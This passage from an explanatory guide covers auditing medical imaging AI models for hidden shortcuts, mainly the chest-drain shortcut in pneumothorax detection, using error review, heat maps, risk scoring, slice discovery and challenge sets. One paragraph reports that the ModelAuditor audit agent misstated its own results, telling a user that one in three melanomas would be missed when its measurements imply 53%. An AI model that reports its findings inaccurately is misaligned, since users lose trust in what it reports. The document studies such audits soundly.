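The 2.5% error rate also depends on the mix of test images, half of which showed a fracture. The researchers also ran the model on all 4,577 emergency images they had kept out of training, 14% of which showed a fracture. The model's sensitivity and specificity on those images imply an error rate of about 1.5%.

One of the other seven errors was a badly displaced fracture that any doctor would have seen. The remaining six fit no obvious pattern. In the University of Adelaide's news item about the work, *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), the lead researcher says only the audit revealed these risks.

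The model also had trouble at a second hospital, Stanford University Medical Center in California. On 81 hips from there, its AUROC was still 0.980, but at the original threshold it caught only 30 of 40 fractures. To raise its sensitivity above 95% again, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001. They had no reasonable explanation for this, according to *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the study. Reviewers who searched the ten missed fractures for a shared feature might well have found one and been misled by it, since the model still ranked the hips well but the threshold no longer suited its scores. Comparing the scores of all cases, right and wrong, is therefore worthwhile before reading individual images.

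### Finding candidate causes with a causal diagram

Reviewers tend to notice what they already know to look for, so it helps to draw up a list of candidate causes. Liu and colleagues suggest drawing a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Part of the diagram for the missed pneumothorax might look like this:

- large pneumothorax → wide gap beside the lung → image → score
- large pneumothorax → doctor inserts a drain → drain in the image → score
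- patient too ill to stand → X-ray taken lying down → air moves to the front → image → score

If a model receives only an image, a factor can affect its score only through the pixels. A patient's age, for instance, can't affect the score unless it changes something visible, such as bone density. Reviewers can drop any suspected cause that doesn't affect the image.

In the first two lines, the size of the pneumothorax affects the score through both the visible gap and the drain, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

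| Candidate cause | How it could affect the score | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment devices | A drain appears in the image after treatment | Misses without a drain, false alarms with one |
| Positioning | In a patient lying face up, air may leave no clear edge | Misses mainly in patients who were lying down |
| Scanner | Machines differ in contrast and sharpness | Errors concentrated on one machine or site |
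| Coexisting disease | Emphysema can leave air pockets that resemble a pneumothorax | Errors in patients with emphysema |
| Rare anatomy | A curved spine changes the outline of the lungs | Scattered errors that share an unusual feature |

There are published examples of several of these. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They also plotted brain MRI scans from four sites and found that the largest differences were between sites before they standardised the images. If one site had supplied more of the patients with a disease, a model could have learnt to recognise the site instead of the disease. The hip audit is an example of coexisting disease and unusual anatomy.

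The diagram also helps reviewers decide what information to collect, such as the patient's position and the make of scanner. The man in the emergency department was standing, and the model flags other pneumothoraces in images from the same machine. The radiologists see no emphysema or unusual anatomy. The main remaining explanations are the absence of a chest drain and the small size of the pneumothorax.

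### What heat maps can suggest

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to show which areas most influenced the model's score. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a common method called Grad-CAM. It starts from a late layer of the network, whose output is a stack of small grids, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. For each grid, the software calculates a weight *w*, which is how much the score would change, on average, if the values in that grid rose slightly. If *A* is a grid's value at a given position, then:

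heat at that position = *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + … (or zero, if the sum is negative)

The software then stretches this small map to the size of the X-ray.

Heat maps can reveal features that reviewers would not have thought to check. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) describes how an earlier team used similar maps on chest X-rays and found that they highlighted the letters marking the left and right sides, which a radiologist searching the lungs for disease would probably ignore.

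In the hip audit, the heat tended to lie along the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone, while the outer edge often stayed dark. The inner edge forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that doctors also check because a fracture can break it. In the displaced fracture that the model missed, the outer edge was clearly broken, but the fragments happened to form a plausible unbroken curve along the inner edge. The researchers suggested that the model might treat this false Shenton's line as a sign of an intact hip.

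This hypothesis is useful because it predicts which other fractures the model would miss. But Oakden-Rayner calls it speculative, and the maps can't show whether it is right. The outer edge often stayed dark even in fractures the model diagnosed correctly, so a dark outer edge doesn't explain the miss.

A heat map can't confirm a cause, partly because it is coarse. The DenseNet-121 network described earlier reduces an image 512 pixels wide to a grid of 16 by 16, so each position covers 32 by 32 pixels. A drain and the edge of the lung can easily fall in the same position, and heat there wouldn't show which of them affected the score. Another reason is that Grad-CAM measures how the score responds to slight changes inside the network, whereas removing a drain from the image is a large change. Mercolli and colleagues add that imperceptible changes to an image can mislead some explanation methods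 as well as the models themselves.

The low score on the man's X-ray adds another difficulty. A map of what raised the score may show little heat anywhere, whether the model relies on drains or can't pick up a faint edge.

Wang and colleagues cite a framework that requires explanations of medical imaging models to be falsifiable hypotheses about something physically real. For example, "a drain in the lower left of the chest raises the score" would qualify, but "the model focused on the lower left of the chest" would not.

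### Turning a hunch into a testable statement

A testable hypothesis names the feature, the change in output that the feature should cause, the rival explanation, and a result that would refute the hypothesis. "The model relies on chest drains" is too vague, because almost any result could fit it. Investigators should write down all four parts before running the model on new images, so that they can't adjust the hypothesis to fit the results. The table lists them for the chest drain and the false Shenton's line, with illustrative details.

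| | Chest drain | False Shenton's line |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | A drain visible in the image | Displaced fragments that leave a smooth inner curve |
| Predicted change | Among pneumothoraces of the same size, sensitivity is at least 30 percentage points higher with a drain | Scores are lower than for equally displaced fractures that break the curve |
| Rival explanation | Pneumothoraces without a drain are smaller and harder to see | The missed image had another problem, such as poor contrast |
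| Refuting result | A gap of less than 10 points among cases of the same size | Similar scores for both kinds of fracture |

In the invented hospital's figures, the model's sensitivity is 95% for pneumothoraces with a drain and 40% for those without, a gap of 55 points. If the model relies heavily on drains, much of this gap should remain when the investigators compare pneumothoraces of the same size. If size explains the whole gap, it should almost disappear. A remaining gap of 10 to 30 points could mean that both drains and size contribute, or that there were too few cases to tell.

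A hypothesis also has to fit the cases the model got right. The model flagged eight pneumothoraces without a drain, so the hypothesis that it needs a drain to detect a pneumothorax can be ruled out before any testing.

Even if the hypothesis holds for the group, it may not explain the man's X-ray. If it does, adding a realistic drain to his image should raise the score substantially, perhaps from 0.08 to above the threshold of 0.50. If the model missed his pneumothorax only because it is small, adding a drain should make little difference.

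### Deciding which hypothesis to test first

A review may produce a dozen hypotheses, and gathering images to test each one takes time. A common way to rank them comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a method that the aerospace and car industries have used widely and hospitals took up in the early 1990s. A team maps the steps of a process, lists how each could fail, and scores each failure for severity and frequency, and often for how hard it is to detect. The team then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number.

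In an example where AI helps to read scans, Mercolli and colleagues rate each problem from 1 to 10 for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. An unreliable model scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. An unsuitable input scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, partly because staff would more easily notice that the output was wrong.

The hip audit scored only severity and frequency, each from 1 to 4. Liu and colleagues explain that they left out detectability because most of the failures would be hard to detect in the existing workflow, so the scores would have been much the same. A severity of 4 meant that a failure could injure or kill a patient, while 1 meant no injury and no need for intervention. Frequency ranged from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day).

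Suppose the invented hospital applies these scales to two hypotheses. The first is that the model misses untreated pneumothoraces because they have no drain. This could kill a patient but happens only occasionally, so it scores 4 × 2 = 8. The second is that skin folds cause false alarms, which waste a radiologist's time and might lead to an unnecessary scan. This happens several times a day, so it scores 2 × 4 = 8.

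Few doctors would consider these two problems equally urgent. The scores match because multiplying the ratings counts a severity of 4 as exactly twice as bad as a severity of 2, although the scale only ranks it as worse. The hospital could just as well number the four severity levels 1, 2, 3 and 10, which would keep their order but give the missed pneumothoraces a score of 20 and the false alarms 8. If it renumbered the frequency levels the same way instead, the false alarms would score 20 and the missed pneumothoraces 8.

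Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, call the multiplication mathematically flawed for this reason. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)* replaces the multiplication with a hazard score that staff read from a table. Liu and colleagues keep the risk priority number but use it only to rank risks. They warn against treating it as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable risk. A high score also doesn't make a hypothesis more likely to be true.

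The ranking also covers only the failures that someone has thought to list. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with incident reports. Omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure, accounting for seven of the 22 relevant incidents, but neither team had listed them. Likewise, the subgroups that the hip researchers chose in advance did not include abnormal bones. A list based on experience therefore also needs the failures found in the error review.

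The invented hospital breaks the tie by severity and tests the missing drain first.

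## Finding blind spots with clustering and language models

The hip audit's reviewers could recheck all 400 test images for abnormal bones, but an archive of 100,000 X-rays is too large to check this way. Slice discovery methods automatically search such an archive for subgroups on which a model errs, without anyone having to specify in advance what the images in a subgroup have in common.

*GH-ESD* (2025) gives the traditional definition of an error slice, or blind spot. If τ is a margin that the investigator sets beforehand, a subgroup qualifies when:

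average error in the subgroup − average error overall > τ

The invented hospital's model missed 60% of the pneumothoraces without a drain and 16% of all pneumothoraces, a difference of 44 percentage points. The 16 missed cases also form a subgroup, with an error rate of 100%, but identifying that subgroup isn't useful. The images in a useful subgroup must resemble one another, so most methods rely on clustering.

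### From images to ranked clusters

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, describe four steps that slice discovery methods usually follow, although some skip the second.

1. **Represent each image as numbers.** Just before its final step, a network has reduced an image to a list of numbers called an embedding. The network in this study, ResNet-50, produces 2,048 of them. Images with similar lists have features in common, though not always ones that a person would notice.
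2. **Reduce the dimensions.** Clusters are hard to find among lists of 2,048 numbers, because most images end up about equally far apart. Many methods keep only the directions in which the images vary most. Olesen and colleagues instead trained a small extra layer that compresses each list to 128 numbers and still predicts the diagnosis, so that it preferably keeps information the model uses.
3. **Cluster.** A Gaussian mixture model treats each cluster as a cloud of points with a centre and a spread, and adjusts the clouds until they fit the data. Adding clouds always improves the fit, so the software applies a penalty for each extra one to settle how many there should be. It clusters diseased and healthy images separately, so a cluster can contain misses or false alarms but not both.
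4. **Rank the clusters by error.** The study uses the Brier score, where the true label is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − true label)²

A perfect model scores 0. The man's X-ray, with a predicted probability of 0.08, contributes (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85, whereas a probability of 0.47 would contribute only 0.28. An error rate at a threshold of 0.50 would count both equally as misses. AUROC can't be computed within these clusters, because a cluster of diseased images has no healthy ones to compare them with. One drawback of the Brier score is that it also gets worse when a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are too low. The hip-fracture model at Stanford seems to have had that problem.

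A small cluster can score badly by chance, so the software repeatedly draws a random sample of images from each cluster, with replacement, and recalculates the score. It then picks as worst the cluster whose recalculated scores have the highest 2.5th percentile. For example, it would rank a cluster of 300 images with a score of 0.50 and a range of 0.46 to 0.54 as worse than a cluster of 12 images with a score of 0.60 and a range of 0.35 to 0.80.

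Taking embeddings from the model itself requires white-box access. With only black-box access, an investigator can take them from a separate network such as CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. However, that network's embeddings may not capture the feature that causes the model's errors.

### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

Olesen and colleagues wanted to explain why chest X-ray models perform differently for men and women. Earlier researchers had found that the gap persisted when the training data contained equal numbers of each, and another team had ruled out breast shadows as the cause.

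They used two public collections, CheXpert and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept one image per patient, with equal numbers of men and women, and trained the network on ten random splits of the data. They held back the images that radiologists or non-experts had already labelled for whether a drain was visible. These were 3,543 NIH images, all with a pneumothorax, and 972 CheXpert images, some with a pneumothorax and some without.

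The best and worst clusters differed in how many drains they contained, which suggested that the model relied on drains. The model did worst on pneumothoraces without a drain and on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. (One sentence of the paper says that the worst clusters had too many drains among pneumothoraces and too few among the other images, but this is apparently a slip, since the Brier scores for the labelled groups show the reverse.) The model also gave higher probabilities to images with drains in both collections, in both sexes, and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. The size of the pneumothorax can't easily explain the higher probabilities in patients without one, as with the invented hospital's false alarms.

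The drains were not equally common in men and women:

| Share of images with a drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

In CheXpert, a model that relies on drains should raise more false alarms in men, because more men have a drain without a pneumothorax. In the NIH images, it should detect more of the men's pneumothoraces. The same shortcut could therefore disadvantage men in one collection and favour them in the other, all else being equal.

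The researchers then calculated the AUROC for each sex on two CheXpert test sets. The difference between men and women was significant on the set with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not on the set in which drains were equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). They concluded that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

A non-significant result after balancing doesn't prove that the gap has disappeared. Suppose, for illustration, that the AUROC gap is 0.030 (95% confidence interval 0.015 to 0.045) on the natural test set and 0.015 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.040) after balancing. The second interval includes zero, so the gap is no longer significant, but it also includes 0.030, so balancing may have changed nothing. Balancing often means discarding images, and a smaller test set widens the interval even if the gap stays the same.

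An investigator who wants to show that the gap has gone needs to decide beforehand how small a gap would be negligible, say 0.010, and then show that the whole interval lies between −0.010 and 0.010. To show that drains explain part of the gap, they need to test how much it shrank and calculate an interval for that change. *VERITAS* (2026), a system that tests clinical hypotheses on medical images, uses the smallest effect that would matter to label a hypothesis supported, refuted, underpowered or invalid, so a test with too few patients doesn't count as a refutation.

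The p-values in the drain study are also limited because they come from ten resamplings of one collection. They show that the result holds up when the data are split differently, but ten new groups of patients would be stronger evidence. The clusters also differed in the patients' other diseases. Olesen and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation but did not pursue it.

The drain labels are uncertain too. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothoraces they examined from the NIH collection, but here the figure is below 50% for both sexes. Olesen and colleagues note this kind of discrepancy and urge caution. If many of the labels are wrong, the balanced test set wasn't fully balanced. Still, the model gave higher probabilities when drains were present in every group, which is good evidence that it uses drains or something that accompanies them. It is less clear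 how much of the gap between men and women the drains explain.

### A possible new shortcut: ECG cables

Olesen and colleagues repeated the search with atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air and shrinks. Looking through the best and worst clusters, they noticed that heart monitor (ECG) cables seemed much more common in some than in others. They then checked 100 random images from each cluster for visible cables.

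| Images with ECG cables | Worst cluster | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| Atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The model does badly on patients who have cables but no atelectasis and well on patients who have both, which is the pattern a shortcut would produce. Clustering let the researchers find this pattern by labeling only 400 images.

However, these percentages describe only the most extreme clusters, and the people who labelled the images were not radiologists. Patients on a heart monitor also tend to be sicker, and staff more often X-ray them lying in bed, so the model could be responding to their position or to signs of other illness rather than to the cables. Olesen and colleagues suggest that cables may explain the gap between men and women for atelectasis. They report a test set balanced for drains but none balanced for cables, and they do not report adding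 cables to images or removing them, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Putting a cluster into words

A cluster comes without a description, so someone has to look through it and guess what the images share. Radiology reports can make this quicker. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, cluster images together with their reports and file headers, and need only black-box access to the model. They then look for words that are typical of the errors:

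distinctiveness of a word = its average weight in the error cluster − its average weight in correct cases of the same class

A word has a high weight in a report if it occurs often there and rarely in other reports. Comparing cases of the same class keeps the list from filling up with words for the disease itself.

The researchers tested the method by planting faults in models and checking whether it found them. They trained each model on 1,000 chest X-rays and tested it on 300, a fifth of them from the group that the fault affected. They repeated this 100 times. One model learnt to detect pneumothorax from images in which patients with tubes or other support devices mostly did not have it, the reverse of the usual association. Another model's training images included very few side views of enlarged hearts. In a third model's training set, 30% of the frontal images with abnormal findings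 had the wrong label.

The measure of success was Precision@10, the share of the ten images most typical of a cluster that belong to the affected group. The baseline was the share of all misread images that belong to that group, without clustering.

| Planted fault | Images only | Best combination of data | No clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices as a shortcut | 0.57 | 0.64 (image and header) | 0.47 |
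| Too few side views | 0.62 | 0.91 (header only) | 0.30 |
| Wrong labels | 0.67 | 0.74 (report and header) | 0.67 |

The most distinctive words for the shortcut consistently included words such as "tube" and "line", so a reader could have guessed the fault. But clustering raised precision only from 0.47 to 0.64 at best. The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because the header records the view directly. With wrong labels, clustering often did no better than listing the errors.

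These results are also somewhat optimistic because the software produced up to five clusters per model and the researchers reported the one with the highest Precision@10. An investigator who doesn't already know the fault can't choose the best cluster this way. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tests subgroup discovery on synthetic data and on real data with unknown subgroups. It describes each subgroup using recorded patient and scanner data, which helps only when those data include the relevant feature.

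### LADDER: from report sentences to hypotheses

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose explanations for an imaging model's errors. LADDER starts with a class of images, such as all those with a pneumothorax, and looks for what the correctly read ones have that the missed ones lack.

It first has to make images and sentences comparable. A vision-language network converts both into lists of numbers, so that an X-ray and a sentence describing it get similar lists. LADDER learns a simple formula that translates the features of the model under investigation into the same kind of list. If *x* is the translated list for an image, LADDER calculates:

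Δ = average *x* of correct cases − average *x* of missed cases

It then compares Δ with every sentence in a large set of reports. If *t* is the list for a sentence, the match is the dot product Δ · *t*, found by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. Suppose the lists had only three numbers and Δ were (0.4, −0.1, 0). A sentence about a chest drain (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) would score 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35, and a sentence about a normal heart (0.1, 0.5, 0.7) would score 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01. The sentence about the drain fits the difference between correct and missed cases much better.

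For medical images, LADDER passes the 100 best-matching sentences, but not the images, to the language model GPT-4o. For pneumothorax, one sentence described little change in three chest tubes on the left, and another mentioned tubes from earlier drainage. GPT-4o returns a list of features the imaging model may depend on, with five example sentences for each. The instructions avoid words such as "tube" that would give away the answer.

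LADDER tests each hypothesis *H* by scoring every image for the feature. If *t*_H is the average list for the five sentences, then:

*s*_H = *x* · *t*_H

Images that score below a cut-off count as lacking the feature. If their error rate exceeds that of the whole class by at least 10%, LADDER reports them as an error slice.

For the NIH images, the three hypotheses closest to the known shortcut concerned chest tubes, air trapped in separate pockets, and the size and extent of the pneumothorax. The invented hospital is trying to choose between two of these. According to LADDER, the model correctly classified about 98% of the pneumothoraces with tubes and 31% of those without.

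The 31% may be too low, because the same paper reports 60.3% for that type of network on pneumothoraces without drains. The figures probably differ because the 60.3% relies on separate drain labels, whereas LADDER used its own scores to select the images for the 31%. These scores come from the features of the model under investigation. A missed pneumothorax may therefore score low for "pneumothorax with a chest tube" even if a tube is visible, because the model detected little sign of a pneumothorax. LADDER would then put the image in the group without tubes and exaggerate the gap.

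LADDER also uses its scores to retrain the final step of the model on held-out data in which a suspected feature is equally common in images with and without the disease. It makes one corrected version per hypothesis and picks between them for each new image. This raised performance on pneumothoraces without drains from 60.3% to 76.2%, compared with 70.5% for an established method that needs feature labels. The average AUROC fell from 87.4% to 86.8%.

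### What LADDER depends on

LADDER can find a feature only if the reports mention it. Radiologists routinely mention drains, but few would record a faint grid pattern from a scanner or a slightly cropped edge. The reports don't have to describe the same patients as the images; for the NIH collection, the report sentences came from another hospital's collection. Ghosh and colleagues also tried using descriptions that other AI models had written from the images, but for chest X-rays these worked less well than real reports.

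Header data can fill some of the gaps. On a set of mammograms, LADDER found a 19.5% difference in accuracy between patients aged 70 or over and the rest. It also found a 10% difference between images that store black as a low number and those that store it as a high number. The second difference may come from inverted greyscale, which an investigator checks for before suspecting the network, but it could also reflect which machines or clinics produced the images.

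The main comparison with other methods relies on biases researchers already knew. LADDER's Precision@10 on medical images was about 50% higher than that of two earlier methods, but the biases to be found were chest drains for pneumothorax and calcium deposits for breast cancer. The drain shortcut is well known, and GPT-4o's training data may well describe it, so the model could suggest it even when the instructions leave out the word "tube".

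One experiment partly answers this concern. Ghosh and colleagues added a yellow and a red box to photographs of birds and, in 95% of the training images of one class, put the yellow box to the left. LADDER identified the boxes' position as a cause of errors, and GPT-4o could not have remembered this shortcut from earlier research. However, the captions LADDER searched already described the boxes and their positions. Finding an unknown shortcut in real scans would be more convincing if other researchers then confirmed it on new images.

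### Systems that propose and run their own tests

LADDER follows a fixed sequence of steps, but some later systems use an agent, a language model that chooses which tests to run and what to do next. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent for image models in general. The agent proposes a feature the image model may rely on, tests it, and revises its explanation until it reaches a conclusion. It then checks how well the explanation predicts the image model's behaviour on new images with and without the feature, and starts again if the prediction fails.

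Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built ModelAuditor, an agent specifically for medical images. The user first tells it where the hospital will use the model. Two copies of a language model then debate which performance measures to use and which of 22 kinds of image change to try, such as different lighting, blur or compression. ModelAuditor applies the changes to a sample of images, measures the effect, and writes a report with likely causes and remedies. An audit takes about ten minutes and costs less than 50 US cents.

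In one audit, a change in brightness lowered a skin cancer model's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The agent told the user that the model would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, and Kuhn and Buettner repeat this claim in their own text. But a model with a sensitivity of 0.47 misses 53% of melanomas, and this one missed 41% even before the change. Anyone using such an agent's report should check its conclusions against the measurements.

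Kuhn and Buettner validated the audit on photographs from other hospitals, where lighting and framing varied more. The model's AUROC fell by over 15%, which they took to confirm the agent's hypotheses. But the patients, cameras and diseases may also have differed, so the drop doesn't establish that lighting or framing was responsible.

They also tested the agent's remedies by retraining models on altered images and testing them on data from other sources. For chest X-rays, they trained four types of network on CheXpert and tested them on the NIH images. The agent's choice of alterations improved AUROC more than a standard set did. This is good evidence that the agent's advice is useful, but weaker evidence that its diagnoses are right, because varied training images can help for many reasons. Changing an image's blur or brightness also can't show whether a model relies on a chest drain.

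*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tackles the drain shortcut by breaking chest X-rays down into 12,288 features and keeping the 120 that best separate images with a pneumothorax from the rest. A language model then rates how misleading each feature is, without seeing any drain labels. In one version of the instructions, it judges whether the feature marks a tube, drain, catheter or line, and in the other, only whether it marks something that isn't itself evidence of a pneumothorax. The second version is closer to a real investigation, in which nobody knows the shortcut yet, though the language model's training data may have described the drain shortcut.

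### Freezing a hypothesis before testing it

An agent can try hundreds of explanations in an afternoon, and some will fit by chance. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to prevent this. Before testing a hypothesis, the system sets the affected cases, the expected direction of the effect, the smallest effect that would count, and the statistical test. A human reviewer should write down much the same details. After the test, the verdict is "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive".

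EvalRx also corrects for the number of tests, often with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. At the usual 5% level with *m* tests, the limits are:

limit for the *i*th smallest p-value = 0.05 × *i* / *m*

The procedure accepts the largest p-value that is within its limit, and every smaller one. With nine tests, a single strong result needs a p-value of about 0.0056 or less. In an example with a model that answers questions about charts, the system examined nine signals and kept one, whose p-value was about one in a million.

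Liu, Jin and colleagues tested EvalRx on language, image and audio models with general, non-medical benchmarks. Accuracy on cases not used to choose the repair improved in all 12 combinations of model family and data type, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. The diagnoses have weaker support because, in these experiments, the system tested each hypothesis on the same cases used to form it. Setting more cases aside would have left too few in each subgroup. Freezing the test doesn't remove this circularity, which also affected the 50% error rate in the hip audit.

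One of the repairs also shows that a successful fix doesn't establish a cause. On a set of audio questions, EvalRx raised a model's accuracy from 43.0% to 60.2%, but testing refuted one of its three hypotheses about the original errors and was inconclusive on the other two. The researchers report the improvement without claiming to know why the model had failed.

The invented hospital has only black-box access to the model, so it uses a separate network to cluster 2,000 pneumothorax images from its archive. The cluster where the model performs worst holds 150 images, of which 120 show no drain and 110 show a small pneumothorax (illustrative numbers). The hospital now has many more cases like the man's, but most of them show a small pneumothorax and no drain. To tell whether the small size or the missing drain explains the errors, it needs images of small pneumothoraces with a drain and large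 ones without.

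## Testing a hypothesis on real cases chosen for the purpose

Small pneumothoraces with a drain and large ones without are uncommon, so an investigator has to search for them. The result is a challenge set, a collection of images gathered or made to test one stated hypothesis. It needs enough images of every kind for which the hypothesis implies a prediction. For the drain hypothesis, these include images of patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. The set doesn't have to resemble the hospital's ordinary patients.

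### Four groups of images

| | Drain visible | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| **Pneumothorax** | Treated, with some air left | Untreated, like the man in the emergency department |
| **No pneumothorax** | Lung re-expanded, or a drain put in to remove fluid | Most chest X-rays |

The investigator runs the model on all four groups and compares its sensitivity and its false alarm rate with and without a drain.

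| Result, among pneumothoraces of the same size | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Drain raises both sensitivity and false alarms | The model relies on the drain or something that accompanies it |
| Drain changes neither | Size, or something else, explains the original gap |
| Drain raises false alarms only | The model mistakes the tube, or air the radiologist missed, for a pneumothorax |
| Drain raises sensitivity only | The drain helps only alongside other signs, or the treated cases are easier to see for some reason other than size |

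If the false alarm rates are close to zero in both groups, the investigator should also compare the model's scores, since a drain could raise a score from 0.05 to 0.30 without causing a false alarm.

A model may raise more false alarms on X-rays with chest drains because it has learnt to associate drains with pneumothorax, which they treat, or because it mistakes the drain for the margin of a collapsed lung. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists thoracic tubes among the common sources of false alarms, along with skin folds and the edges of ribs, all of which can look like that margin. Including X-rays with feeding tubes or other lines helps to separate the two faults. A model confused by thin bright lines should react to these too, while one that has learnt the association with treatment should react mainly to chest drains.

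The four groups also allow more revealing AUROC comparisons than the usual one. If a model detects only drains, its AUROC is 1 when all the pneumothorax images have drains and the others have none. It is 0 when only the images without a pneumothorax have drains, because the model scores every one of them above every pneumothorax image. It is 0.5 when all the images have drains or none do. Faint disease can bring an AUROC down to 0.5 but can't by itself push it lower. So if the AUROC is well below 0.5 when untreated pneumothoraces are compared with drained patients who have no pneumothorax, that is strong evidence that the model relies on drains.

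### What published tests of the drain hypothesis found

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues formed the drain hypothesis by reviewing errors. A radiologist looked through the mistakes a public DenseNet-121 model made on the NIH images, noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, and then labelled the test set for drains. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 for those without.

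These figures are not quite consistent. If 80% of the pneumothoraces had drains and all three figures used the same images without the disease, the overall AUROC should be about 0.91. An overall AUROC of 0.87 would imply that about 59% had drains. The overall figure may come from a different set of images, but the gap of 0.17 is large either way.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison with new models, each trained on 4,000 to 24,000 CheXpert images. They tested the models in three scenarios, each with 300 pneumothorax images and 300 others. The AUROCs below are averages for models trained on 24,000 images.

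| Scenario | Pneumothorax, drain | Pneumothorax, no drain | Neither | AUROC, CheXpert | AUROC, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 150 | 150 | 300 | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| Without drains | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0.767 | 0.655 |
| With drains | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0.847 | 0.811 |

More training data narrowed the gap only slightly. On the CheXpert images, it fell from 0.104 with 4,000 training images to 0.080 with 24,000. But none of the three scenarios includes patients with a drain and no pneumothorax, so the results would look much the same if the models ignored drains and the treated pneumothoraces were easier to see.

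Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, added the missing group and also graded the pneumothoraces by size. Their 3,062 X-rays, all of patients lying on their backs, included 293 with a tube but no pneumothorax. They tested CheXNet, a well-known public model, and three prototypes from Siemens Healthineers. One prototype, trained entirely on public images, had an AUROC of 0.767 for one-sided pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.601 for those without. This prototype couldn't distinguish patients who had a pneumothorax but no tube from patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax at all, even when the gap beside the lung was wider than 2 cm, so small size can't explain the failure.

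For the final prototype, the training data included outlines of the pneumothorax in every positive image. Its AUROCs were 0.892 with a chest tube and 0.831 without, and the difference was no longer significant for pneumothoraces larger than 1 cm. The final prototype was also trained on different images, so the outlines may not be the only reason for the improvement. Models evidently differ in how much they depend on chest tubes, so each one needs its own test. For CheXNet, *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* also reports poor performance on pneumothoraces without tubes in every size group.

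Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, held size roughly constant by taking the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces in a public dataset, 457 with a chest tube and 138 without. They tested eight foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. With a simple classifier on top, MedImageInsight found 97% of the small pneumothoraces with a tube and 50% of those without. The other seven models found 84–96% with a tube and 44–58% without.

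A supplementary table labels these figures as AUROCs, but they are almost certainly sensitivities. For the cases without tubes, every value corresponds to a whole number of images out of 24, 25, 28, 29 or 32, and those five numbers add up to 138. Li and colleagues describe the results without tubes as no better than random guessing. That is too harsh if the figures are sensitivities, because a classifier that flags half of the small pneumothoraces and few other images does better than chance. The gap of up to 47 percentage points is still large.

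Li and colleagues also trained models to outline the pneumothorax. This gives a rough check on whether pneumothoraces were harder to see in the cases without tubes, and they apparently weren't. After full retraining, all eight models and a ninth used for comparison outlined small pneumothoraces slightly better when there was no tube. The best overlap score was 0.31 without a tube and 0.26 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

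### Whether newer models escape the shortcut

Newer models that learn from images together with text, known as CLIP-based models, have the same problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on the NIH images. Five did better on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The abstract says that all six did worse without drains, but the results section makes an exception of CXR-CLIP. That model may show no such gap only because it detects pneumothorax poorly with or without drains, since its AUROC for the condition on another dataset was 0.45, where 0.5 is guessing.

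One of the five was MedCLIP. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a simple classifier on its image features and found a much smaller gap, between an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they also split the images without a pneumothorax by drain, so each AUROC compares images that all have drains or all lack them. The presence of a drain can't help the classifier rank images within either group, so the small gap is weak evidence that it ignores drains.

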